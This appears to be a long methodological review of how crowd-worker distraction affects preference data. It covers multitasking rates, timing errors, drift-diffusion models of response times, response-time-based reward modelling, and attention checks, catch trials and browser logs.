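Many crowd workers have to watch other tabs as part of the job. On MTurk and several similar platforms, such as Clickworker and Microworkers, new tasks appear at unpredictable times and go to whoever accepts them first. Lascău, Brumby and colleagues (2024), in *Sometimes It's Like Putting the Track in Front of the Rushing Train*, describe these workers as permanently on call. In their diary study, workers spent 22% of their daily working time on unpaid waiting and searching. In video recordings of twelve 90-minute sessions, the figure was 17%. When tasks were scarce, workers watched shows or browsed while they kept an eye on the platform. They took no breaks when tasks were plentiful, and switched between them to catch new ones.

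The tools workers use add to the distraction. Williams, Mark and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 full-time MTurk workers and concluded that the scripts and browser extensions they relied on encouraged task switching. Workers lose money if they ignore an alert for a well-paid task while they finish comparing two photos, even when the researcher has asked for their full attention.

Participants' homes can also be distracting, and instructions to find a quiet place are of little use to people who don't have one. Almost all the workers Lascau and colleagues surveyed worked mainly from home, 40% of them in shared rooms. One mother worked in the living room because the attic office was unsuitable for her toddler. Of those without a private workspace, 55% wanted one, mainly because of noise and interruptions.

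On a standard questionnaire about multitasking, 60% of these workers leaned towards switching between tasks rather than finishing one at a time, and the workers' average score was close to that of college students. But this preference predicted behaviour only weakly. Workers who scored higher for multitasking stayed away slightly longer each time they switched, with a correlation of 0.14.

Researchers can do more about boredom than about any other reason for distraction. Drody and colleagues describe attention as a trade-off in which people look for something else to do once a task offers too little in return, and they cite laboratory work in which higher motivation reduced multitasking. In the survey by Necka and colleagues, participants who more often believed that surveys measured something meaningful reported less multitasking. This is only a correlation, but explaining the purpose of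 a study takes little effort.

### Laboratory participants drift too

People in laboratories also lose concentration, so distraction may not be a problem specific to online research. Drody and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which participants' minds wandered between 30% and 70% of the time, and they call this roughly similar to their own multitasking rates. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because their 38% is a share of people and the mind-wandering rates are shares of time. The absences in the browser logs come to only about a tenth of a session.

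The objection is strong on those numbers. A laboratory participant's mind may wander for longer than an online participant spends in other tabs. The Chicago survey also supports the objection. Campus participants reported being sleepy for 32% of their laboratory study time, compared with 12% for MTurk workers online, and they also reported more answering without thinking.

But online participants also daydream, and multitasking may either replace that daydreaming or add to it. Drody and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were free to multitask reported less mind wandering, which suggests some replacement. In Albert and Smilek's first experiment, however, the MTurk group both multitasked and daydreamed more than the Prolific group. Multitasking probably replaces some but not all daydreaming, to a degree that differs between groups of people.

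Online response times would contain more extreme values than laboratory ones even if participants were equally attentive on average. A participant who daydreams in a laboratory is still facing the screen, with nothing else in the room to hold her attention for long, whereas one who loses interest at home can leave the task for eleven minutes.

### What the rates mean for short preference queries

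Participants in these studies mostly copied prescriptions, filled in long questionnaires or memorised shapes. Hardly any of the studies asked people which of two options they preferred, so applying the distraction rates to preference queries takes some guesswork.

The browser logs are easiest to apply to response times. Suppose a participant answers 60 queries at 10 seconds each and switches away once every five minutes. The session will contain about two interruptions, so each query has about a 3% chance of being interrupted. If each interruption lasts 28 seconds, two of the 60 response times will be nearly four times as long as they should be. In both logging studies, however, the mean number of switches was well above the median, so many sessions would have few interruptions and some would have a great many.

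None of these rates can be used as a lapse rate, the share of answers that are careless. If 38% of participants multitask, it does not follow that 38% of answers are careless, or even that 38% of participants ever give a careless answer. Participants who switch to another tab cannot click on a photo until they return. Those who keep clicking while watching a film are a greater concern, and their browser logs look normal.

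Distraction probably harms preference answers less than it harms performance on the tasks in these studies. In Albert and Smilek's task, the shapes disappeared after a second and a half, so a glance at a phone could make a correct answer impossible. When participants compare two photos, the photos usually stay on the screen until they choose. Drody and colleagues mention that multitasking may matter less for decision-making, but they did not test this. Distraction would affect comparisons of two long summaries more than comparisons of two photos, because a reader who is interrupted halfway may not start again.

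It is harder to guess how often people would switch to other tasks during such a session. Preference queries have no deadline, so they are more like the students' questionnaire than the timed task. There is also a pause after every click while the optimiser works out what to show next. Gould, Cox and colleagues studied similar pauses in *Now Check Your Input*, where data-entry software briefly blocked people from continuing. Short pauses encouraged people to check their work, and longer ones encouraged them to switch to something else. A slow optimiser may therefore cause some distraction itself, because a participant who opens another tab during the wait may still be looking at it when the next pair of photos appears.

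## What does a slow decision mean?

A person may answer slowly because the two options are almost equally good, there is a lot to read, she is careful or generally slow, her device lags, or something interrupted her. Several recent methods for learning preferences assume the first reason and treat a slow answer as a sign of a weak preference. These methods do well in simulations, which don't include interruptions. When researchers tried one of them on real annotation times from crowd workers, the times were no more useful than random rankings.

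### How much time each cause adds

Devices usually add the least to recorded decision times. In *The timing mega-study*, Bridges, Pitiot and colleagues (2020) had a robotic finger press a button exactly 100 milliseconds after a white square appeared on a screen, and compared this with the time the software recorded. The finger did this 1,000 times for each combination of software, browser and operating system. With most browser-based programs, the error varied by less than 10 milliseconds between trials.

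Bridges and colleagues used a button that was faster than the equipment most participants have. Standard keyboards add 20 to 40 milliseconds, and in an earlier test they cite, touchscreens and keyboards lagged by 50 to 70 milliseconds in most set-ups. *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* (Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2020) measured key presses on ordinary desktop and laptop computers instead, and still found the timing reasonably accurate.

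A lag that is the same on every trial does little harm, because it cancels out when researchers compare two conditions. *A New Remote Guided Method for Supervised Web-Based Cognitive Testing* (Leong, Raheel and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that used two different programs to time the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word. The average time was 552 milliseconds with one program and 632 with the other. But the extra time people needed when the word and its colour conflicted, which is what researchers want to measure, was similar in both.

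Most responses in cognitive tests take between 400 and 2,000 milliseconds, so a keyboard delay of 40 milliseconds can add as much as 10% to the measured time. The delay is negligible for preference queries, which take longer.

Slow-loading pages can also add to answer times. In *User Performance Indicators In Task-Based Data Collection Systems*, Chamberlain and O'Reilly (2014) analysed answer times from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players mark what the expressions in a text refer to, such as whom "his" means. A typical annotation took 3 seconds on the game's own website and 6 seconds in its Facebook version. They suspect that loading the Facebook page around the game caused some of the delay, because even the fastest annotations in that version took 2 seconds. Careless players may also have lowered the website's figure, since almost a third of all answers on the website took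 2 seconds or less.

The same study tried to separate the time that players spent reading, deciding and clicking:

- **Reading.** Players took longer when there was more text on the screen.
- **Deciding.** Wrong annotations took 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 10.1 seconds for right ones. Chamberlain and O'Reilly suggest that these players found the question hard or did not understand the task.
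- **Clicking.** The median was 5 seconds for answers that needed one click, 9.8 for two clicks and 12 for three. Chamberlain and O'Reilly attribute 2 to 4 seconds to each click. That seems long for moving a mouse, and the answers with more clicks were probably also harder. One click was enough to mark an expression as new, whereas two clicks meant finding an earlier mention of it.

Interruptions can be much longer than any of these. In the same data, the longest answers took 123 seconds with one click, 293 with two and 509 with three, after Chamberlain and O'Reilly had removed everything above 512 seconds. The game did not record what these players were doing, but someone who took eight minutes to make three clicks had probably left the task.

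The absences in the browser logs described earlier lasted 28 seconds on average, about 700 times as long as a 40-millisecond keyboard delay. But reading an extra 112 words at four words a second also takes 28 seconds, so a long chatbot response can slow a decision as much as a short phone call.

Comparing online and laboratory times does not separate the causes of slow decisions either. Leong and colleagues describe a study in which people answered cognitive tests more slowly online than in a laboratory. Depending on the test, 16 or 17 of the 18 online participants reported distractions, while nobody in the laboratory did. Distraction probably explains part of the delay, but using their own devices and having nobody to ask about the instructions may also have slowed the online participants.

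### The drift-diffusion model

An optimiser can learn from response times only if it has a rule that links them to preference strength. Most methods use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of two-way choices in psychology and neuroscience. It treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Suppose a person compares photo A with photo B:

1. She first takes in what the photos show. This part, the non-decision time, does not depend on which photo she prefers.
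2. She then weighs the evidence, starting from a total of zero. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. On average the total changes by v per unit of time. This drift v is her preference strength, positive if she prefers A and negative if she prefers B. Random noise also pushes the total up and down.
3. When the total reaches an upper boundary, +a, she picks A. If it reaches the lower boundary, −a, first, she picks B. A more cautious person has a larger a, because she needs more evidence before she decides.

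A strong preference moves the total quickly to one boundary. If the photos are equally good, v is zero and only noise moves the total, so the decision takes longer and could end at either boundary.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas for the simplest version of the model, in which the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time:

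P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If v is zero, the mean decision time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the preference strength multiplied by 2a, so a researcher who ignores the decision times is using the usual model of choices.

The table applies the formulas to two preferences and two levels of caution.

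| Preference and caution | v | a | Picks A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, ordinary caution | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Weak preference, ordinary caution | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Strong preference, high caution | 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |
| Weak preference, high caution | 0.2 | 2 | 69% | 3.80 |

If we set the time unit to 10 seconds, a person with ordinary caution takes about 5 seconds on average when her preference is strong and 10 seconds when it is weak. A very cautious person with a strong preference also takes 10 seconds, so the average time cannot distinguish her from a person with ordinary caution and a weak preference. Their choices can distinguish them if each answers the same query many times, because the very cautious person picks A almost every time and the other picks it 60% of the time.

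A single response time is weak evidence of how strong a preference is, even without interruptions or differences in caution. In the model with a = 1, response times have a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.32 for the strong preference, and a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.80 for the weak one. The distributions overlap so much that many strong preferences produce slower answers than many weak ones.

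The simplest version of the model also implies that, for a given pair, a person takes as long on average to choose A as to choose B, even if she rarely chooses B. In Phrase Detectives, wrong answers took longer than right answers to the same question. This does not necessarily contradict the model, because the answers came from different players. Players who found a question hard would have had a smaller v, which makes people both slower and more often wrong.

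### Recovering preference strength

Choices and times together give an estimate of preference strength. Code each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. In the drift-diffusion model, the mean of these numbers is tanh(va). Dividing it by the mean decision time cancels the tanh:

mean choice / mean decision time = v/a

With v = 2 and a = 1, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time gives an estimate of 2. With v = 0.2, the mean choice is 0.197 and the mean time is 0.987, so the estimate is 0.2.

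The result is v/a rather than v, so the estimate for a person who is twice as cautious is half as large. This matters when a researcher compares people, but not when an optimiser serves one person whose caution stays constant, because dividing all her utilities by the same number doesn't change which photo she likes best.

Decision times help most when preferences are strong. Suppose a person answers the same query 20 times. The chance that she picks A every time is 70% with v = 2 and over 99% with v = 4. From 20 identical choices alone, an optimiser can infer that she prefers A but can only poorly estimate how strongly. Her mean decision times are 0.48 with v = 2 and 0.25 with v = 4, so she takes about half as long to decide when her preference is stronger.

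### What an interruption does to the estimate

Suppose interruptions add an average of 0.5 time units to each answer. If a unit is 10 seconds, that could be a 30-second interruption in one answer out of six. The choices stay the same, but for the strong preference the mean time rises from 0.482 to 0.982. The estimate therefore falls from 2 to 0.98 (0.964 divided by 0.982). An optimiser that uses it would underestimate the strength of the person's preference by about half.

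The estimate of the weak preference falls less, from 0.2 to 0.13, or about a third. The same delay therefore also narrows the gap between strong and weak preferences.

With enough repeated answers, a researcher might notice a mismatch. A person with ordinary caution and a preference strength of 0.98 would pick A 88% of the time, but this person picks it 98% of the time. The mismatch doesn't prove that the person was distracted, because a more cautious person would also be slow and consistent. People usually answer each query only once, which is too few answers to make this comparison.

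The harm from interruptions also depends on when they happen. If they come at random moments during decisions, longer decisions are interrupted more often. With one 28-second interruption per five minutes of work, mean times increase by about 9% for strong and weak preferences alike, so all estimates shrink by the same proportion and the ranking of the photos stays the same. By contrast, a participant who is still in another tab when a new pair appears adds a delay unrelated to how hard the choice is. Such delays shrink the estimates of strong preferences the most, as in the example with 0.5 units.

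These calculations describe averages over many answers. In a session of 20 queries, one long interruption can make a strong preference look like indifference, while the other 19 estimates stay correct.

### Learning from simulated times

Li and colleagues tested whether response times help in bandit problems, in which a program must find the best of several options with limited resources. Here the limited resource was time, and every answer used some of it. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then ran simulations based on the fitted models. In these simulations, the program that used both choices and response times picked the wrong option consistently less often than the one that used only choices.

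Asking mainly about close pairs, where choices carry the most information, did worse than either of the other approaches. Li and colleagues point out that people take longer over close pairs, and that the program does not know in advance which pairs are close.

They also ran the program without giving it the non-decision time, so that it used the whole response time, and this made little difference. The result is reassuring about short, regular delays, such as those from a keyboard, but it does not cover half-minute absences that affect only some answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable response times, which may be hard to get from crowd workers, whose focus can vary. They suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable answers.

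*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the approach to the large, passively collected datasets typical of AI training, which rarely contain several answers to the same query. The method first roughly estimates the utilities and the average time each query should take, then corrects the utilities using the difference between the expected and recorded times.

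They designed the correction so that small errors in the first step almost cancel out. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows exponentially as preferences get stronger if the method uses only choices, but much more slowly if it also uses decision times. Their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data were consistent with this.

The protection against small errors may not help much with interruptions. If a person needs 5 seconds to choose but leaves for 28, the recorded time is 33 seconds, more than six times the time they needed. Sawarni and colleagues also note that the non-decision time is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. Two people with equally strong preferences may then have very different times just because one had to read a longer response.

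*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives another theoretical argument for using response times. It considers a model that must adapt to a new person from example answers, without further training. It proves that choices alone cannot guarantee correct adaptation to every new set of preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if people follow the drift-diffusion model. Distracted people may not follow the drift-diffusion model closely enough for this result to apply.

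### Using only the order of the times

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) makes weaker assumptions about response times. The method groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as all answers from one annotator, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains a reward model to assign larger utility differences to the faster comparisons. If an annotator took 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds over three comparisons, the method treats the first preference as the strongest and the third as the weakest, without specifying how much they differ in strength.

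The method never compares one person's times with another's, so it avoids the problem of people who are habitually slow. In simulations with annotators of different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match a standard model that used all the choices but no times. The gain was largest when the times contained no noise: with the full dataset, ResponseRank predicted 82.1% of new choices correctly, compared with 77.7% for the standard model. When the times came from a drift-diffusion model, the figures were 77.7% and 76.3%.

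Kaufmann and colleagues also tested a method that uses a fixed formula to convert response times directly into utility differences. On the noise-free data, it reached 83.2% when all annotators had the same speed, but only 64.2% when their speeds differed. Differences in speed alone, with nobody distracted, made this method much worse than ignoring the times.

Ranking also limits the damage from a long interruption, because a ten-minute absence can only move a comparison to the bottom of its group, as a one-minute absence might. The model still learns that this was the annotator's weakest preference in that group, which may be wrong. The simulations included random noise and differences in speed but no separate interruptions, so they do not show how often this error would occur with real crowd workers.

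### Real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues then applied ResponseRank to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared chatbot responses, with four people judging each pair. The researchers used one judgment as the choice and tried several signals of preference strength: the annotation time, whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight, and the agreement among the four judgments. As a control, they trained models on random rankings. They tested all the reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores good responses above bad ones.

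| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6% |
| Annotator's own statement | 53.2% |
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random rankings | 47.7% |
| Annotation time | 47.2% |

Using the real times was about five points worse than ignoring them, and no better than using random rankings. On new comparisons from MultiPref itself, accuracy was 72.4% with the real times, 72.2% with random rankings and 70.9% with choices alone. Since random rankings helped almost as much as the real times, the improvement probably came from the training procedure and not from any information in the times.

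The correlations support the same conclusion. Annotation time rose with text length, with a typical correlation of 0.47 for each annotator, but its correlation with agreement was only −0.08. If fast answers reliably marked strong preferences, the correlation with agreement should have been much more negative. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened it to −0.05. However, agreement is an imperfect measure of preference strength, since two people can feel strongly and still disagree.

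Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation form made the recorded times less informative. Annotators also had to state how strong their preference was, judge the responses in several categories and justify their decisions, and the recorded time covered all of this. Someone who chose in 10 seconds and then spent a minute on the rest of the form would have a time of 70 seconds. Interruptions may have made the times even less informative, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not measure them.

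The result is therefore a reason not to use the total time spent on a long form. It is weaker evidence about photo comparisons, where a person looks at two pictures and clicks once, because those times would include less reading and no written justifications. They would still include interruptions.

Agreement between annotators worked better, but it takes more judgments to collect. A model trained with it matched the choice-only model with about 30% fewer comparisons, but each comparison needed four annotators instead of one, so the total number of judgments was about 2.8 times as high. Agreement is a good use of existing data that has several judgments per pair, but using it instead of response times in a new study would mean collecting many more judgments.

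### When people have different preferences

Response times may also help when a developer pools answers from people who disagree. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer photo A, with v = 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer photo B, with v = −2. If a = 1 for everyone, about 52% of choices go to A, but the average preference strength is −0.25, so the group would be better off with B. A developer cannot detect this from the choices alone, because many other mixtures of preferences would also give 52%.

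The decision times contain the missing information, since B's supporters decide in 0.48 time units on average and A's supporters in 0.92. But dividing the mean choice by the mean time is not enough, because the result for this mixed group is about +0.04, which still favours A.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by weighting each answer according to its response time. With the boundary a set to 1, their formula gives a weight of 3 to an answer after 0.25 time units, 1 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after one unit and 0.004 after two. They prove that the weighted average of the choices, coded as +1 and −1, approaches the true average preference as the number of answers grows. This holds even if each person answers only once and anonymously, and even if the researcher does not know a, which the method estimates from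 the response times.

They tested the method on almost 14,000 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate the average of the participants' individual preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 answers, while choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Adding decision times improved an estimate that was already close, and the benefit could be larger where a minority feels strongly, as in the photo example.

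The formula gives slow answers almost no weight. This is unexpectedly useful when participants are distracted, because an interrupted answer contributes almost nothing to the average, however long the interruption lasted. If interruptions affect supporters of A and B equally, they weaken the estimated preference but should not reverse it.

Fast, careless clicks are a bigger problem. With a time unit of 10 seconds, a click after half a second has a weight of 19, the same as 19 answers that each took 5 seconds. A few participants who click as fast as they can could therefore outweigh many careful ones, unless the researcher first removes impossibly fast answers.

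The main theory also assumes that everyone has the same boundary. If supporters of B are more cautious than supporters of A, they will answer more slowly and the method will underestimate how much they care. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and over time, and discuss possible adjustments.

They urge developers to log response times in future preference datasets, because doing so costs almost nothing and does not require identifying anyone. This is sensible even if the times prove too noisy for some uses, since nobody can reconstruct them later. But MultiPref already had a single total time for each annotation, and that was not enough. A more useful record would include when the options finished loading, when the annotator made her choice, when she completed the rest of the form and whenever she left the page, as well as the length of the texts.

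## How can distracted participants be detected?

Researchers can often identify people who click without looking, and they can record when someone leaves the study page. Partial attention is much harder to detect, such as when someone watches television and glances at each pair of photos before choosing. Attention checks work better when they resemble the real queries, but the data can still be poor after researchers remove everyone who fails. Since 2025, researchers have also had to consider that an AI system may be taking the study and passing the checks.

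### Why preference queries are hard to check

When crowd workers answer factual questions, such as whether a photo contains a dog, a researcher can mix in photos whose answers are already known and count the mistakes. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends including such trials when comparing people with AI. But when workers are asked which of two photos they prefer, no answer is wrong. A participant who always chooses the darker photo may be careless, have a very bright screen or like dark photos.

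Removing participants because they disagree with the majority would remove real differences in taste along with careless answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries which of four chatbot responses they preferred, and found large differences within every country.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They add questions that have a right answer, repeat some queries, ask participants to explain their answers, record browser activity, or ask participants afterwards whether they were distracted.

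### Instructional checks

An instructional check puts an unusual request in the instructions to test whether people read them. *Conducting perception research over the internet* (Woods, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which participants saw a scale with nine buttons, but the text told them to click a small circle at the bottom of the screen instead. Even in a laboratory, 46% failed. The same people had just done two classic decision-making experiments, and the expected results appeared only when the researchers excluded those who failed.

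In a follow-up, participants had to repeat the check until they passed. Those who had failed at first then performed like everyone else on the next task. The check may be more useful as a reminder than as a filter, especially when an optimiser serves one person and nobody else can answer for her.

Experienced online participants often do better on these checks. In a later comparison by Hauser and Schwarz, also described by Woods and colleagues, 61% of laboratory participants failed the check, compared with 5% of MTurk workers. The workers could have recognised it from earlier studies, but familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they also did better on a task about the price of a soft drink, where the result depends on attention.

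An instructional check tests only whether someone read one piece of text. A participant can pass it and then watch a film during the next 60 queries. Someone who skips the instructions because "which photo do you prefer?" needs no explanation will probably fail the check, but may still answer every query carefully. *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* notes that researchers still debate whether these checks are useful, partly because they can irritate participants, who may then answer the rest of a survey differently.

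### Catch trials

A catch trial is a query with an obvious answer, mixed in with the ordinary ones. In a photo study, it could show a normal photo next to one that is almost black.

Gao, Dey and Ahammad (2017), in *Perceived Performance of Webpages In the Wild*, used catch trials for subjective comparisons. Participants watched videos of two web pages loading side by side and chose the one that seemed faster, or said they were about the same. Five of the 21 pairs had an obvious answer, and participants passed if they got at most one of these wrong. Someone choosing at random among the three options would pass 4.5% of the time, compared with 19% if there were two options.

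Of more than 5,400 sessions, 51% were complete and passed the check. The other 49% include sessions that people stopped early, so not all of them reflect carelessness. Gao and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers, mostly through social media, who had little reason to finish if they got bored.

Catch trials detect constant carelessness much better than occasional lapses. A participant who lapses on 20% of trials, and chooses at random between two photos when she does, will get a given catch trial wrong 10% of the time. With five catch trials, she has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake but only an 8% chance of making two or more, so a researcher who allows one mistake will almost always keep her.

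Catch trials are useful for estimating a whole group's lapse rate, which is the share of answers that are random clicks. A random click between two photos is right half the time, so the lapse rate is about twice the error rate on catch trials. If participants get 6% of the catch trials wrong, roughly 12% of their answers are lapses. This estimate assumes that the catch trials are obvious and that people lapse on them as often as on other queries.

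If catch trials stand out, people may not lapse as often on them as on other trials. Sasaki and Yamada (2019), in *Crowdsourcing visual perception experiments*, measured the faintest stripes that people could see. A striped patch appeared for a twentieth of a second, and participants said which way it tilted. In one version, 166 people did 560 of these trials online, in four sessions. Halfway through each session, they had to solve an easy sum with five possible answers.

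The sums ruled out only 10 people (6%), but another 74 (45%) gave unusable data. Most of these 74 did worse as the stripes became clearer, the opposite of what you would expect from someone trying to see them. In the laboratory, only two of 24 participants gave unusable data.

Someone choosing at random would solve all four sums about once in 625 attempts, so nearly all of the 74 participants who did must have paid attention when a sum appeared. But some may still have clicked through the tedious trials without much care, or had unsuitable screens, which no attention check would detect. Sasaki and Yamada doubt that the check worked as intended, because solving a sum is very different from judging the tilt of a patch.

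### Are the remaining data good?

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, tested whether excluding people who fail catch trials leaves good data. Between May and September 2024, they recruited three groups of MTurk workers in the United States. The first had no entry requirement (305 people), the second was limited to workers with an approval rate of at least 95% (296 people), and the third was limited to "Masters", workers Amazon had selected for good past performance (59 people).

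Everyone rated eight statements about their phone use, and a reworded version of each, on a seven-point scale. These ratings have no right answers, but an attentive person should rate both versions similarly. Shimoni and Axelrod therefore calculated the correlation between each person's two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two sets follow the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated.

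They also inserted five catch items, two of which were easy sums. Another two were statements people should agree with, for example that a runner who finishes a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The last was a statement people should reject, that someone diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad.

| Result | No requirement | 95% approval | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both sums | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |
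| Also passed the two statements to agree with | About 40% | About 40% | At least 90% |
| Passed all five | Under 20% | Under 20% | At least 90% |
| Average correlation, before exclusions | 0.11 | 0.2 or lower | About 0.7 |
| Average correlation among those who passed all five | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | About 0.7 |

Excluding people who got a sum wrong made almost no difference to the correlations. Also excluding those who failed the checks where the right answer was to agree raised the average correlation only from 0.11 to 0.16 in the group with no requirement. This is probably because people who click near the top of every scale will agree that the runner is tired without reading the statement. Workers in the two larger groups did give higher ratings overall, and their ratings varied little between statements. The statement about cancer detects this habit because its right answer is at the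 bottom of the scale.

Only the strictest rule substantially improved the data, and it excluded more than 80% of the workers in the two larger groups. Shimoni and Axelrod repeated the study with more than 600 new participants and added a questionnaire about boredom. The results were similar, although the workers who passed all five checks came closer to the Masters.

The correlation is an imperfect measure of attention, because a careful person who feels much the same about all eight statements could also have a low correlation. But this is unlikely to explain the large gap between 0.11 and 0.7, especially when so many of the same workers failed obvious questions. In an ordinary study, nobody would have noticed the problem, because few questionnaires repeat every question.

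Requiring a 95% approval rate made no significant difference, possibly because researchers rarely reject work and almost every worker meets the requirement. Ou and colleagues used the same threshold on Prolific, where it may work differently. The pass rates are specific to MTurk in 2024, but easy checks could be weak anywhere.

For photo queries, the findings suggest that catch pairs should look like ordinary pairs and that the right answer should appear equally often on the left and right. Making the difference between the two photos less obvious would detect more people who only glance at the screen. It would also wrongly flag more of the people who answer carefully, since some may prefer the photo that the researcher considers spoiled.

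### Repeated and mirrored queries

Asking the same query twice tests consistency without requiring a right answer. The difficulty is that careful people also contradict themselves. If a person picks photo A over photo B with probability p, and her two answers are independent, she picks A both times with probability p² and B both times with probability (1 − p)²:

P(same answer twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

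The table applies this formula to people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with and without a lapse rate of 20%.

| Preference strength | Chance of picking A | Same answer twice, no lapses | Same answer twice, 20% lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 52% | 51% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 57% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 76% |

Someone who clicks at random gives the same answer to a repeated two-choice question 50% of the time. A sincere participant with a weak preference, who does so 52% of the time, is practically indistinguishable from her. Repeating a question therefore helps detect random clicking only when sincere participants have a strong preference.

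Suppose a researcher repeats five pairs and flags anyone who gives the same answer both times on three or fewer of them. This rule flags 81% of people who click at random. It also flags about 7% of careful people if the preference strength is 3 for every pair, and 79% of them if it is 0.4. The researcher should therefore repeat pairs for which earlier answers suggest a strong preference.

Inconsistent answers become harder to interpret as the optimisation progresses. Early queries tend to compare very different photos, while later ones more often compare several good ones. Even a careful participant will therefore contradict herself more often towards the end, which a researcher could mistake for tiredness. Memory can also make a distracted participant look consistent, because she may recognise a pair and repeat her earlier choice without looking properly.

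Showing a pair of photos again with the sides swapped helps to detect people who always click the same side, because they contradict themselves every time. Agreement far below 50% across several swapped pairs is therefore a sign of clicking by position. Koyama and colleagues reversed their slider for this reason.

Repeated queries take time, but the optimiser can use both answers. By contrast, a choice between a normal photo and an almost black one gives it very little information about the person's taste.

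### Written reasons in the Community Alignment dataset

Asking people to explain a choice can show whether they looked at the options. An explanation such as "I prefer the left one because the face isn't in shadow" is hard to write without seeing the photo. The researcher can check whether the explanation fits the options without judging the preference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used written reasons and catch trials when collecting Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators for training chatbots. The annotators came from a data-labelling company and earned $28 to $90 an hour. In each round of a conversation, they picked their preferred response from four.

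Each annotator began with ten training tasks. Across the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant. If the request was for a school science essay, for instance, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. Annotators trained in groups of 500 from the same country and language, and a group could move on only after passing at least 85% of its tests.

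These thresholds could let many careless people through. If each person did ten tasks and 9.4% of tasks were tests, each person saw about one test, so few could fail twice unless some received several. A person choosing at random among four responses passes a quarter of the time. A group could therefore reach 85% even if a fifth of its members choose at random, as long as everyone else passes every test.

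The written reasons provided a further check. During training, annotators had to justify every choice. Auditors rated the reasons in a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and a group could move on only if at least 85% of those reasons were medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators gave reasons for 28% of their choices. The researchers removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted text or seemed to be using AI.

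In total, they removed more than 350 annotators, equal to about a tenth of the 3,603 in the dataset. They do not report how many annotators failed each check, so it is unclear which check was most useful.

Written reasons also affect who can take part. Annotators in France, Italy, Brazil and India had to write them in English so that the auditors could read them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may not represent people who don't speak English. Some careful participants may also be unable to explain why they like a photo. Since writing takes longer than clicking on a picture, it would be sensible to ask for reasons only after a few randomly chosen queries, and to stop timing the response before the writing starts.

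### Browser logs

Browser logs can show which answers coincided with a participant leaving the survey window, whereas a failed attention check usually casts doubt on all of that participant's answers. *TaskMaster*, a free tool that Permut, Fisher and Oppenheimer published in 2019 for the widely used survey program Qualtrics, records how often participants leave the window and how long they stay away.

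Click and submission times can locate a pause more precisely, by showing whether it came before or after the participant's choice. *A Bilingual Dataset for Testing Web Probing in the US and India* includes the times of the first click, the last click and the submission for every page, and the number of clicks.

Leaving the page seems largely unrelated to failing attention checks. *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* used TaskMaster to track when MTurk workers left the page while answering political questions they were not supposed to look up. The correlation between leaving the page and attention-check scores was −0.06, which was not statistically significant. Four other measures of careful answering correlated with those scores at 0.59 to 0.69.

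The log and the checks therefore identified mostly different people. The log can still be accurate, because someone who leaves to look up an answer may be breaking the rules but trying hard to answer correctly. Someone who leaves to reply to a message may still choose carefully between two photos.

A strict rule against leaving the page would also exclude many people. In *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory*, 99 participants each made 140 comparisons while the program logged every click outside the browser tab. About half never left the tab, 24% left two to five times and 5% left more than ten times. Excluding everyone who left even once would have removed about half the sample, although the researchers found no evidence of careless answering. The highest count was 17 absences, which would affect at most 12% of that person's comparisons if each absence fell within a single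 comparison.

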